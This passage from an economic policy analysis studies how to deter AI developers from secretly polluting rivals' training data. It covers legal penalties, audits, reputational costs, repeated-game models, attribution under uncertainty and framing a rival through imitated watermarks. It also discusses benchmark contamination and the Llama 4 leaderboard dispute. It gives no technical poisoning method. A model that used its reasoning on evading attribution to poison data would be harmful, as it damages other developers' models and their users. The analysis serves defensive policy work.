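Penalties for individuals may deter better than these figures suggest. An employee who is asked to upload the exercises won't receive the $30 million but could go to prison. Even a small chance of prison may lead the employee to refuse, or to keep the messages that show who gave the order.

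### Raising the chance of a sanction

Doubling the probability of a sanction from 3% to 6% would halve the penalty needed to deter a polluter, to $500 million. Several new laws let outsiders examine what AI companies do internally, but none clearly covers data that a company publishes elsewhere under a false name.

Illinois SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. Such audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety commitments, which concern dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control over a model. An auditor examining how a company trains its models might come across an unusual filter list, but would have no particular reason to ask whether a marketing contractor had uploaded programming exercises to another company's website.

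California's AB 1405 provides for a public register of auditors and standards for their conduct, which could make audits more trustworthy. It does not extend audits to a company's anonymous uploads.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, in some cases examine its source code, and order changes. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in the table, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which would deter it if the chance of a sanction exceeded 5%. But the Commission can impose this fine only for breaches of the Act, and polluting training data is not in itself a breach.

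These powers could still produce evidence. If a developer hid a list of polluted pages when documenting its data sources and filters, the Commission could fine it for giving misleading information. But the Commission has to suspect something first, and a company's records about its own models need not include text it wrote for other developers' models.

The Commission's older competition powers go further. If it suspects an abuse of dominance, it can inspect a company's offices without warning and copy business records, including emails and invoices. Those records could show that the company paid for the account that uploaded the exercises. This is probably the most useful power for investigating data published outside the company, but again it would not normally apply to a polluter that isn't dominant.

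Protecting whistleblowers may achieve more than audits, because an insider can report conduct that nobody thought to look for. In the previous section's example, a 5% chance that an employee came forward raised the overall chance of a proven case from 3% to nearly 8%. This would lower the necessary sanction from $1 billion to about $380 million, which is close to but still above the $300 million in triple damages in the table.

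A US law from 2020 protects employees who report criminal antitrust violations, but it covers only agreements between companies, not one company's attempt to monopolise a market. So it might protect an employee who revealed that two developers had agreed to pollute a third's data, but it would not protect one who revealed that a single developer had done it alone.

A more direct rule would require large developers to keep a private record of every dataset and web page that they or their contractors publish, including any published under other names. An auditor could compare the record with payments to hosting companies and content agencies. A determined polluter would leave its campaign out of the record, but it would also have to hide the payments. Every employee who knew about the campaign would know the record was false.

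## Would reputation and repeated dealings restrain a few large firms?

Concern for reputation would probably restrain a polluter less than it restrains a company that cheats its own customers, because pollution mostly harms other developers' customers. Repeated dealings among a few developers could make restraint worthwhile, but only if they notice pollution fairly often and have a punishment they would actually carry out.

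### What misconduct costs a company's reputation

Economists usually estimate reputational loss from the fall in a company's stock market value when news of its misconduct breaks. They subtract the fines and damages the company will probably have to pay, and treat most of the remainder as the cost of lost trust, which may lead customers to leave or lenders to charge more.

Accounting fraud has a high reputational cost. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied all 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misreporting their finances between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their market value. About a quarter of that loss corrected for the false accounts, 8.8% reflected expected legal penalties, and two-thirds was lost reputation. At these averages, a $10 billion company would lose $3.8 billion, including about $0.3 billion for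 legal penalties and $2.5 billion for reputation.

For environmental violations, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* that companies' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, so lost trust can explain little of the loss. The asset manager Mirova gives more detail in its summary of the paper, which has the same title.

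| | Accounting fraud | Environmental violations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 585 companies, 1978–2002 | 478 violations, 1980–2000 (148 with known fines) |
| Average fall in market value | 38% | 1.69% when the press first reported an allegation |
| Average legal cost | $23.5 million | $13.2 million in fines or damages, $93.6 million in clean-up and compliance |
| Reputation's share of the loss | 66.6% | About 20.5%, which could be due to chance |

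The reputational figures are what remains after other costs are subtracted, so they include any costs the researchers missed, such as the disruption of replacing the managers responsible. But this is unlikely to explain the whole difference between 66.6% and a figure that may be zero. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the environmental analysis and again found no significant reputational penalty in either the original period or more recent data. Wehrly worked on both studies, so the second is not fully independent.

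People probably punish a company when they fear it will harm them. Diners avoid a restaurant that served spoiled food, but most will keep eating at one that poured its used oil into a river. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) supports this. Among companies penalised by UK financial regulators, it found reputational losses of nearly nine times the fines, but only when the misconduct harmed customers or investors. A working paper of the same title (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) reports that fines for harming third parties had, if anything, a weakly positive effect on share prices.

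### Which kind of harm is pollution?

Training-data pollution seems more like dumping waste in a river than selling spoiled food, because the direct victims are rival developers and their users. The polluter's own customers get the same product as before, and some might even benefit if the polluter's model now compares better with others.

The classification greatly affects deterrence. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that pollution would earn a developer $30 million, the legal penalty is $300 million, and the chance of a proven case is 3%. If the developer suffers no reputational loss, the expected cost is $9 million, so pollution is profitable. If the reputational loss is 7.5 times the legal penalty, as for accounting fraud, the total loss rises to $2.55 billion and the expected cost to about $77 million, which is more than the developer would gain. Nobody knows what the multiple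 would be for an AI developer.

Three things could bring the reputational penalty for pollution closer to that for fraud. First, many businesses use models from several developers, so a polluter may harm some of its own customers through a rival's product. Second, customers may wonder whether a company that secretly spoils its rivals' data would also secretly alter the answers it sells. The backlash against Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard shows how quickly users can object to secret alterations. Third, a developer depends on scarce researchers who can easily find another job, and some would not want to work for a saboteur. Share-price studies capture the loss of these researchers only if investors foresee it.

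### Samsung's paid posts about HTC

A business precedent from Taiwan resembles pollution, though it targeted people instead of models. In October 2013, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung's local unit NT$10 million (about $340,000) for an internet campaign that praised Samsung's smartphones and attacked those of HTC, a Taiwanese competitor. According to Dawn's *Samsung fined in Taiwan for hiring critics to attack rival* (2013), Samsung hired people to write the posts through a Taiwanese unit called Opentide. These writers concealed their connection to Samsung, as did Samsung employees who posted reviews themselves. *Samsung fined $340,000 for astroturfing in Taiwan* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2013) describes students who falsely reported that HTC's latest phone was "constantly crashing".

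A leak exposed the campaign. Marketing Week's *Samsung fined for posting fake HTC reviews* (2013) reports that the commission began investigating in April, after a website published what it claimed were internal documents about the scheme. Samsung Taiwan apologised for "any inconvenience and confusion" and said it had stopped posting such articles. The commission therefore had a tip and a partial admission before it had to prove anything from the posts.

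The fine was less than half the maximum of NT$25 million. Samsung Electronics made an operating profit of roughly $9.6 billion that quarter, so the fine equaled about five minutes of profit. *Taiwan body fines Samsung for blasting local rival* (2013) reports smaller fines on two Taiwanese trading companies that the commission held responsible for running the campaign. Samsung was fined even though it had used these companies as intermediaries.

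The sales each company lost because of the campaign are harder to estimate. NDTV notes that HTC had its first quarterly loss that year, but its phones were already selling poorly, so the loss does not show that the posts worked. There seems to be no public estimate of how many customers Samsung lost. Samsung remained a leading smartphone maker, which suggests that the scandal did it little lasting harm, even though the posts deceived possible customers as well as attacked a rival.

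### The dispute over Llama 4

The AI industry has had at least one episode with a measurable reaction. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model people could download.

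Users noticed the difference within days. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons for others to inspect, criticised Meta for not making the customisation clearer, and changed its rules. It then tested the version that Meta had released, which came 32nd. Meta denied training the models on test questions.

The fall from second to 32nd place shows that a leaderboard's operators can quickly reverse an advantage they gave by mistake. It does not measure how much trust Meta lost, because the released model might have ranked 32nd without any scandal. Meta's share price that week doesn't measure the lost trust either, because US tariff announcements caused huge swings across the stock market.

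The episode did have consequences inside the company. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had lost confidence in everyone involved. An employee considering a pollution scheme might worry more about losing the chief executive's confidence than about how customers would react.

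Meta's case was also much easier to detect than pollution would be. Anyone could download the released model and compare its answers with those on the leaderboard. Meta had put its name on both, while a polluter would leave its name off the pages it planted.

### When restraint pays

Rivals might care about pollution even if customers don't. Large developers compete again with every new generation of models, so if one pollutes now, its rivals could stop refraining from pollution later. Game theorists study this as a repeated game, in which players make the same choice repeatedly and can respond to what happened before.

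Suppose that each year, every developer decides whether to pollute. Each one's annual profit depends on what the others do:

- T is its profit if it pollutes alone.
- R is its profit if everyone shows restraint.
- P is its profit after restraint has broken down.

T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The discount factor δ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how much a firm values next year's profit compared with this year's. If δ is 0.9, a profit of $100 next year is worth $90 now.

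Assume that the developers show restraint until somebody discovers pollution, and then never again. A developer that always shows restraint earns R every year, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total. If it pollutes once, it earns T this year. With probability q its rivals find out, and it earns P in every later year. Otherwise, it goes back to earning R. Polluting once is therefore worth

T + δ × (qP + (1 − q)R) / (1 − δ)

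Restraint pays if R / (1 − δ) is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

(1 − δ)(T − R) ≤ δq(R − P)

The left side is the one-year gain from polluting, and the right side is the expected loss of cooperation in all later years. A developer that escapes detection faces the same choice the following year, so if polluting once isn't worthwhile, polluting repeatedly isn't either.

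Suppose the temptation T − R is 2 and the annual loss R − P is 1. If rivals always discover pollution (q = 1), restraint is the better choice for any developer with a discount factor of at least 0.67. If they discover it only 3% of the time, the discount factor must be at least 0.985. A developer that patient would accept a return of about 1.5% a year, which is far too low for a fast-growing technology company.

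The condition can also show how often rivals must discover pollution. Write r for the annual return that the developer could earn elsewhere, which equals (1 − δ) / δ. Restraint pays if

q ≥ r × (T − R) / (R − P)

For a developer that can earn 10% a year, q must be at least 0.1 × 2, or 20%. If the gain lasted only six months before the rivals recovered, and the developers could respond as quickly, a q of about 10% would be enough.

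The 3% estimate is too low here because it is the chance of a case that would satisfy a court, and rivals can act on weaker evidence. If they only have to notice the damage and tie it to a company, without identifying the model or proving intent, the earlier illustrative figures give a chance of 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. That is still short of 20%, but a modest improvement in record-keeping could raise it that far.

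### Slow discovery

So far, the polluter gains for one year before its rivals can respond. In practice, months pass before the text reaches a finished model, and an investigation takes longer still. If the polluter keeps gaining for k years before punishment starts, the condition becomes

q ≥ ((1 + r)^k − 1) × (T − R) / (R − P)

where q is now the chance that rivals discover the campaign by the end of that time. With the same payoffs and a 10% return, q must be at least 66% if the gain lasts three years. After five years, even certain discovery would not be enough.

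A delay in punishment matters much less if the polluter's gain is brief. If a polluter gains for one year and faces punishment from the fourth year onwards, a discovery chance of only about 24% would be enough to deter it. So stopping the damage quickly, for example by retraining on clean data, may be more useful than identifying the polluter sooner.

### False alarms

Developers will also sometimes suspect pollution when there is none, because a new model can disappoint for many innocent reasons. Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). They considered several firms that have secretly agreed to limit production and keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so a low price could mean that somebody cheated or that demand was weak.

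The firms deal with this by following a rule. When the price falls below a certain level, they all produce more for a fixed period, starting a price war, and then go back to limiting production. If they set the rule well, nobody cheats, so only weak demand sets off price wars. The firms still have to fight them, because cheating would be profitable if they ignored low prices.

The rule doesn't require anyone to identify a cheat. Developers following an equivalent rule would abandon restraint for several years whenever they saw strong signs of pollution, whoever was responsible.

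False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. Let f be the chance of an alarm in a year without pollution, q the chance in a year with it, and L the length of the punishment in years. If D is the value a developer loses when a punishment starts, restraint pays if

T − R ≤ δ(q − f)D

because polluting raises the risk of punishment only from f to q. False alarms also reduce D, since cooperation that may end by accident is worth less. Solving for D and substituting it gives

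q ≥ f + (r / (1 − δ^L) + f) × (T − R) / (R − P)

The table uses the same payoffs and a 10% return.

| Length of punishment | Required q with no false alarms | Required q with false alarms in 5% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 80% | 95% |
| 10 years | 33% | 48% |
| Permanent | 20% | 35% |

Longer punishments deter better, but they also do more harm when imposed by mistake. If punishment were permanent and false alarms occurred in 5% of years, a group of innocent firms would stop cooperating after 20 years on average and never start again.

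If noticing the damage is enough to trigger the punishment, q could be as high as the 50% in the earlier illustration. Permanent punishment would then work as long as false alarms occurred in no more than 10% of years. Keeping them that rare may be difficult because so much model-written text is already on the web.

Developers could reduce false alarms by sharing their reports and requiring more than one before punishing anyone. Suppose there are five developers, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm every year. If one report triggers permanent punishment, the group will have a false alarm in about 23% of years, and the required q rises to 88%. If the rule requires two reports, false alarms occur in 2.3% of years and the required q falls to 27%. The four victims of a real campaign, each with an independent 50% chance of noticing it, would produce at least two reports 69% of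 the time.

The assumption of independence is generous because developers draw on the same sources. A wave of poor machine-written pages could give several of them disappointing results in the same year. A careful group would therefore compare the suspicious texts as well as count the complaints.

### Would rivals carry out the punishment?

A threat deters only if the other developers would still want to carry it out when the time comes. In Green and Porter's model, firms would carry out the threat of a price war because, once it starts, producing more is each firm's most profitable choice.

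Polluting in return is less attractive. Like the original polluter, the punisher would have to keep its own polluted text out of its training data, and could face the same lawsuits. It would also hurt developers that had done nothing wrong. By the time it could act, the first campaign would already have done its damage. A developer might well clean its data instead of retaliating, and a polluter could predict this.

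Excluding the polluter from shared information is a more credible threat because it doesn't damage anyone's training data, and the other firms lose only what the polluter would have contributed. However, the group has to know whom to exclude, so this punishment requires attribution, while a general breakdown does not.

Exclusion must also cost a polluter enough to deter it. Suppose pollution would earn a developer $30 million in one year, the developer can earn a 10% return elsewhere, and its rivals have a 15% chance of identifying it as the polluter. Exclusion would then have to cost it at least $20 million (0.1 × $30 million / 0.15) in every later year. Access to a list of suspicious accounts might be worth that much to a company that loses a lot of business to copiers, but probably not to others.

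A joint decision to exclude a competitor can break competition law. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court declined to treat a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member as automatically illegal, partly because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. Large AI developers might have more trouble passing that test. They would be safer with written rules that set out the grounds for exclusion and let the accused company respond.

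### Cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum

Rival developers already share some security information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were exchanging information to detect distillation that violates their terms of service. The exchange runs through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The report relies on unnamed sources, but it is consistent with Anthropic's public statements.

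This arrangement is evidence that fierce competitors can cooperate on a common problem. They could also exclude a polluter from it. If the Forum extended the arrangement to cover suspicious web pages, it could collect the separate reports required by a two-report rule.

But for now the companies are cooperating against Chinese competitors outside the group, which is easier than policing one another. Distillation leaves account records on the victim's own servers, and a company can share those without admitting that its latest model underperforms. To report suspected pollution, it might have to reveal which pages it trains on and which of its model's abilities have suffered. A member could also make false reports about a competitor.

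The threat of expulsion also works only on firms that take part in the exchange. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in 2024, but Bloomberg names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as participants. The developers these three suspect of distillation never had access, so they could not lose it.

### A related game about test questions

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of French-English language models, includes a game-theoretic model of a similar problem, benchmark contamination, which means training on test questions. Contamination makes honest competitors look worse, though it isn't pollution.

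Each developer i chooses a contamination level c_i between 0 and 1. Its payoff is

u_i = m(c_i − c̄) − αc_i − βp(c_i) − γ

where c̄ is the other developers' average level. The first term is the benefit of having more contamination than the others, and m says how much that benefit matters. The second is the damage to the model's general quality. The third is the chance of detection, p(c_i), multiplied by the penalty β. The last is a fixed cost γ, which a developer avoids entirely if it doesn't contaminate.

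If m is no larger than α, contamination never pays, and every developer chooses zero. If m is larger, the best positive level c* is the point where a little more contamination would add as much to the expected penalty as to the net benefit:

βp′(c*) = m − α

This assumes that the chance of detection rises faster as contamination increases. If the gain at c* also covers the fixed cost, every developer chooses c*. The average level chosen by the other developers doesn't affect this decision, because it lowers a developer's payoff by the same amount whatever that developer does.

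For example, let m = 3, α = 1, β = 4, γ = 0.1 and p(c) = c². Each developer then chooses a contamination level of 0.25. Because they all choose the same level, nobody gains an advantage, but each loses 0.25 from reduced quality, 0.25 from expected penalties and 0.1 from fixed costs. Each ends up with a payoff of −0.6, compared with 0 if nobody had contaminated. A developer that abstained alone would do even worse, with −0.75.

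Raising the penalty can change the outcome abruptly. In this example, raising β from 4 to 8 halves the contamination level, but once β exceeds 10, contamination no longer covers its fixed cost and everyone stops.

Godey and colleagues think real developers probably face the conditions in which contamination benefits them. They did not measure this, but their own experience supports it. They chose not to remove test questions from their training data, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not removed such questions thoroughly.

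Developers can also accidentally contaminate their training data with test questions. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test questions among about 100,000 web documents and found that DCLM's quality filter ranked all the questions from two of the three tests in the top 5%. A developer that kept only the top 5% of documents would raise those questions' share of its data about twentyfold. A developer that cheated deliberately could plausibly blame its filter, much as a polluter could claim that its synthetic text was a by-product.

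The game has only one round, so nobody can retaliate. If the developers in the example played it every year, a developer that contaminated alone would gain 0.15 over mutual restraint, but it would lose 0.6 a year if restraint broke down. The gain would be only a quarter of the annual loss, instead of twice as large. A developer that could earn 10% a year elsewhere would show restraint if its rivals had just a 2.5% chance of catching it. The threat of retaliation is also credible, because contamination is each developer's best choice in the one-round game.

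The ratio of temptation to loss therefore matters as much as the chance of detection, and nobody has measured it for pollution. If all the large developers polluted, they might ruin a resource they all need, and the loss would be very large. But if filters removed most of the bad text, or developers had enough licensed data, they would lose little from a breakdown.

Meeting the condition for restraint doesn't guarantee it, either. If developers expect one another to pollute, and polluting is the best response to that, mutual pollution can continue indefinitely. They need a reason to expect restraint from one another, such as a public commitment or a long period without known cases.

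### When a firm expects to win soon

A developer has less reason to protect future cooperation if it expects to gain a decisive lead, meaning an advantage so large that its rivals cannot catch up or retaliate. In the extreme case, every developer knows which round of dealings will be the last. Nobody can punish pollution in that round afterward, so everyone pollutes. Restraint in the second-to-last round therefore earns no reward, so everyone pollutes then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

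Real developers do not know when or whether such a lead will arrive. Suppose a developer sees a probability h each year that the contest will end before the next round. Its discount factor falls to

δ = (1 − h) / (1 + r)

With a 10% return and the original payoffs, a 10% chance of the contest ending raises the required q from 20% to 44%, and a 20% chance raises it to 75%. If the chance is above about 27%, even certain discovery would not deter the developer. Deterrence depends on what the developer believes, so an overconfident company could be hard to deter even if its lead never materialises.

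However, pollution works slowly. If polluted text takes nine months to reach a rival's finished model, a developer that expects a decisive lead within a year gains almost nothing from it and would probably do better to spend the money and staff time on its own model. The danger seems greatest when a developer expects the contest to last two or three more years, because pollution would have time to work but rivals would have little time to retaliate.

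A developer that expects to lose may value future cooperation very little because it doubts that it will still be competing. The same arithmetic applies, with h as the chance that the company fails or leaves the market. Delaying a rival by a few months might also be worth more to this company than to the leader, since the delay could determine whether investors fund another round.

### Outsiders

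Even if the largest developers restrain themselves, a protest campaign, a criminal group or a small developer can pollute the same sources, and the large developers may then blame one another. The people behind Poison Fountain, for example, want to damage language models in general, so a threat to end cooperation would hardly discourage them.

Outsiders weaken restraint by causing more false alarms and by making the commons worse even when every member behaves well, so members lose less from a breakdown. Suppose outsiders raise the rate of false alarms from zero to 10% of years and reduce the loss from a breakdown, R − P, from 1 to 0.5. With permanent punishment, the required q rises from 20% to 90% (0.1 + (0.1 + 0.1) × 4).

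A developer already in open conflict with the group may also have little cooperation left to lose. The Chinese developers accused of distillation still benefit from clean public data, so they have a reason not to start a cycle of pollution, but threats to withhold information or goodwill would do little to deter them.

The group's members might even keep their own data clean while tacitly tolerating pollution that hurts outsiders. This would be difficult to arrange, because text on the public web reaches members and outsiders alike. The members would need to share a list of the polluted pages, and staff at any of these companies could leak it.

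## Can polluters be deterred when the culprit is uncertain?

Punishment can still deter polluters when victims are unsure who is responsible, as long as polluting makes a company noticeably more likely to be punished. Better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but some improvements in evidence weaken it. Governments could avoid having to name a culprit by charging every possible polluter or by rewarding suppliers of trustworthy data. Both approaches are better suited to synthetic text produced as a by-product of other activity than to deliberate pollution.

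### Several suspects and one victim

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, modelled a victim that faces several possible attackers and cannot be sure which of them, if any, has struck. They had cyberattacks in mind and did not discuss AI developers, so applying their results to pollution is an inference. With developers as the attackers, the model works as follows:

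1. With probability γ, one of n firms, picked at random, gets an opportunity to pollute and decides whether to take it. Otherwise nobody can pollute.
2. The victim may receive a signal, such as a watermark match. The signal can be a false alarm or point to the wrong firm, and the victim can also miss real pollution.
3. The victim decides which firms to punish, if any. It benefits from punishing the guilty firm but loses by punishing an innocent one.

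After a given signal, the probability that firm i polluted is

β_i = γ p_i π_i / (nπ_0 + γ Σ_j p_j(π_j − π_0))

where p_i is the chance that firm i pollutes if it gets the opportunity, π_i is the chance of this signal if firm i polluted, and π_0 is the chance of the signal if nobody did. The sum runs over all n firms. The numerator represents the ways in which firm i could have caused the signal, and the denominator represents all the ways in which it could have arisen, including false alarms.

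Take three firms, A, B and C, one of which always gets an opportunity (γ = 1). The signal points mainly to A, with π_A = 0.6, π_B = π_C = 0.2 and π_0 = 0.05. If each firm would pollute at 10% of its opportunities, suspicion of A is

0.1 × 0.6 / (3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (0.55 + 0.15 + 0.15)) = 0.06 / 0.235

or about 26%. The table compares this case with two others.

| Who polluted, given the signal | Each firm pollutes at 10% of opportunities | B pollutes at 50%, the others at 10% | Each firm pollutes at 20% |
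|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.5% | 20.3% | 37.5% |
| B | 8.5% | 33.9% | 12.5% |
| C | 8.5% | 6.8% | 12.5% |
| Nobody | 57.4% | 39.0% | 37.5% |

In the first case, the signal is probably a false alarm, even though it is 12 times as likely when A has polluted as when no one has. Pollution is so rare in this example that false alarms make up most of the signals, even at a rate of 5%.

### One polluter gives the others cover

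When B becomes more aggressive, suspicion of A (β_A) falls from about 26% to about 20%, so A is more tempted to pollute. Let y be the victim's benefit from punishing a firm divided by the cost of punishing an innocent one. The victim punishes A if y is greater than 1 − β_A. Suppose A knows only that y is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9. The chance that the victim punishes A after this signal then falls from about 17% to 11%.

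Polluting makes the signal 55 percentage points more likely (0.6 − 0.05), so, counting only this signal, it raises A's risk of punishment by about 9.5 points in the first case and 6.3 in the second. If punishment would cost A $1 billion, polluting would be worthwhile only if it earned A more than $95 million in the first case or $63 million in the second.

Baliga and colleagues prove that this effect is general. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and some may attack more. But the escalation is limited, because suspicion depends mostly on how firms compare with one another. If all three firms double their rate of pollution, as in the last column, every firm becomes more suspect because false alarms make up a smaller share of the signals.

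A victim that watches only its main suspect makes it safer for everyone else to pollute. Baliga and colleagues criticize the 2018 US cyber strategy on these grounds, since it concentrated on China and Russia. So far, American developers have publicly accused mainly a few Chinese companies of distillation. If investigators assumed that the same companies were behind any pollution, a developer elsewhere could pollute at little risk.

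A watermark register, an independent body that holds developers' keys and tests suspicious pages, should therefore include small developers as well as those usually suspected. Anyone who publicly accuses a company should say how certain the evidence is and keep investigating the others, since even a correct accusation can help them escape suspicion next time.

### When better evidence backfires

Whether better evidence strengthens deterrence depends on which errors it reduces. The original analysis does not include the examples in the last column, which apply it to a watermark register.

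| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence | Example for a register |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Never weakens it | Replacing keys that favour common phrases |
| More detection, with the source always correctly identified | Never weakens it | Adding a developer whose mark nobody else can produce |
| More detection, with identification unchanged | Never weakens it | Testing a larger sample of web pages |
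| Missing an attack instead of blaming the wrong firm | Never weakens it | Withholding matches too weak to act on |
| More detection, with the source often misidentified | Can weaken it | Adding a style classifier that confuses models |
| Making strong evidence even stronger | Can weaken it | Adding a rare but conclusive mark |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger of poor identification with two attackers, here called A and B. The victim punishes an attacker only when more than 75% sure of its guilt. The victim fails to detect a third of each attacker's attacks. A's detected attacks always produce evidence against A, while B's are equally likely to produce evidence against A or B. If A attacks at 80% of its opportunities and B at 50%, evidence against A is correct 76% of the time and evidence against B is always correct, so the victim punishes whichever attacker the evidence implicates.

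The victim then acquires a tool that detects the attacks by A that the victim used to miss, but attributes them to B. Evidence against B is now right only 38% of the time, so the victim stops acting on it, and B starts attacking at every opportunity. As a result, evidence against A is right only 62% of the time. The victim stops acting on that too, and both firms end up attacking whenever they can without punishment.

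A register should therefore be able to list a text's source as unknown, instead of always naming the closest match. This matters most if the register uses style classifiers, which always return one of the models on their list.

Even conclusive evidence can cause trouble by making other evidence look weaker. In another example, a single firm would gain a third as much from an attack as it would lose from being punished. One kind of evidence appears after 75% of attacks, but also 25% of the time when there was no attack. The victim is willing to punish if it is at least 50% sure that the firm attacked. The firm ends up attacking 25% of the time, the rate at which this evidence makes the victim exactly 50% sure.

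Now suppose the victim learns to recognise a conclusive clue, which appears in a third of the cases that already produced evidence. When there is evidence but no clue, the victim becomes less sure that there was an attack. At the old attack rate, it would be only 40% sure, so it would not punish. The firm takes advantage of this and attacks 33% of the time.

A watermark could have the same effect if investigators treated the lack of a match as proof of innocence, since a company could have used an unmarked internal model. Investigators could avoid this problem by committing to act on payment records as firmly as they would without the register.

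These results assume that attackers know how good the victim's evidence is. A victim that secretly improves its evidence can only benefit, though Baliga and colleagues think it unrealistic that attackers would be completely unaware of the improvement. Their examples use numbers chosen to show that better evidence can backfire, so the examples don't indicate how often it would.

### Whom a polluter would imitate

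A company planning a false flag would probably imitate one that investigators already suspect and can easily recognise. In an extension of their model, Baliga and colleagues let one attacker mimic the others. All else equal, that attacker more often mimics those that are aggressive or easy to detect, identify or copy. Evidence against such an attacker seems convincing, so the real culprit attracts less suspicion.

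In the three-firm example, suppose B can make its pollution look exactly like A's, so that π_B is also 0.6, and the victim knows this. If every firm pollutes at 10% of its opportunities, the signal makes A and B equally suspect, at about 22% each. If A pollutes at 50% instead, suspicion of B falls to about 12%. B is therefore better protected when it imitates a firm that pollutes often, even though the victim knows B can do this.

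Baliga and colleagues cite an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which US officials attributed to Russian military intelligence. The attackers used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already a plausible suspect because of its earlier hack of Sony Pictures.

A register could make honest participants more attractive targets for the same trick. A company that reliably marks all its public output is easy to identify, and a polluter can get a genuine mark by using that company's model. The register's operators should therefore describe a match as evidence of which model wrote a page, and wait to accuse anyone until payment or account records point to the same company. Accusers should also take extra care with new evidence against a company they have already named, because the earlier accusation makes that company a better target for imitation.

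A guilty company can also benefit from being easy to frame, because it can blame an imitator. Baliga and colleagues suggest that this problem helps explain why the United States has been reluctant to retaliate for cyberattacks traced to China.

The model probably understates the temptation to frame a competitor because it assumes that an attacker gains nothing when the victim punishes somebody else. A developer might win customers from a wrongly accused rival. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) makes a more suitable assumption here, that firms contributing to shared training gain both from having a good model and from their competitors having bad ones.

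### What to promise in advance

A victim sees the evidence only after the pollution has happened. It will then weigh the benefit of punishing the culprit against the risk of a mistake, and may ignore the effect on future polluters. A victim that commits to a policy in advance can take that effect into account. Baliga and colleagues find that, compared with no commitment, the best policy never increases any attacker's rate of attack and has the victim punish each attacker at least as much after some signals.

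But the best policy can call for less punishment after some signals. In one example, weak evidence appears a third of the time whether or not the firm attacked, while strong evidence appears after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time otherwise. Without a commitment, the victim punishes half the time after either kind of evidence, and the firm attacks at every opportunity. The best commitment is to punish 75% of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence.

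This raises the extra risk of punishment for attacking from about 17 to 25 percentage points, which is just enough to deter the firm when its gain is a quarter of what it would lose if punished. Punishing after weak evidence would add nothing to deterrence, since that evidence is equally likely whether the firm is guilty or innocent. As attacks become rarer, a larger share of the weak evidence will come from false alarms.

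In 1998, the United States nearly made a serious mistake based on weak evidence after intruders broke into military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators initially blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Developers could publish similar rules for pollution. A payment record backed by a watermark match might lead to a public accusation and a lawsuit, while a resemblance in writing style would lead only to a private request for an explanation. The rules should be toughest for the companies they are most likely to deter. These may not be the most aggressive companies, because a tougher threat has little effect on a company that would pollute whatever the penalty.

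Adding a milder punishment can also weaken deterrence. If a victim could only sue, it might do so whenever it was 80% sure. If it could also issue a cautious public accusation, it might choose that instead because a mistake would do it less harm. A polluter that feared lawsuits would then have less to worry about. The victim could prevent this by promising to sue whenever it has strong evidence. In the model, a new punishment at least as damaging as the existing ones never makes attacks more frequent.

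Advertising one's strength does not always deter attackers either. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) models a victim that can send unverifiable signals about its ability to retaliate. In some equilibria the signals deter the attacker, but in another the victim benefits by luring the attacker into attacking more. A developer that advertises its detection tools may therefore not deter its rivals.

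All this advice assumes that a victim who is sure a company is guilty wants to punish it. That is plausible when the punishment is a lawsuit or exclusion from shared information, but doubtful when it is polluting in return, which also harms the punisher and bystanders.

### Charging every possible polluter

Environmental economists have long studied pollution that nobody can trace to its source. An inspector can measure the fertiliser in a river, for example, but not how much of it came from each farm. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, proposed charging every farm according to the total amount in the water. Segerson's 1988 journal article of the same title made the idea widely known. Each suspected polluter i would pay

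T_i = t_i(x − x̄) + k_i if x is above x̄

T_i = t_i(x − x̄) otherwise

where x is the measured pollution, x̄ is a target level, t_i is a rate per unit and k_i is a fixed penalty for missing the target. If pollution is below the target, the first part becomes negative and the polluter receives a subsidy. A regulator can use the rate alone, the fixed penalty alone or both.

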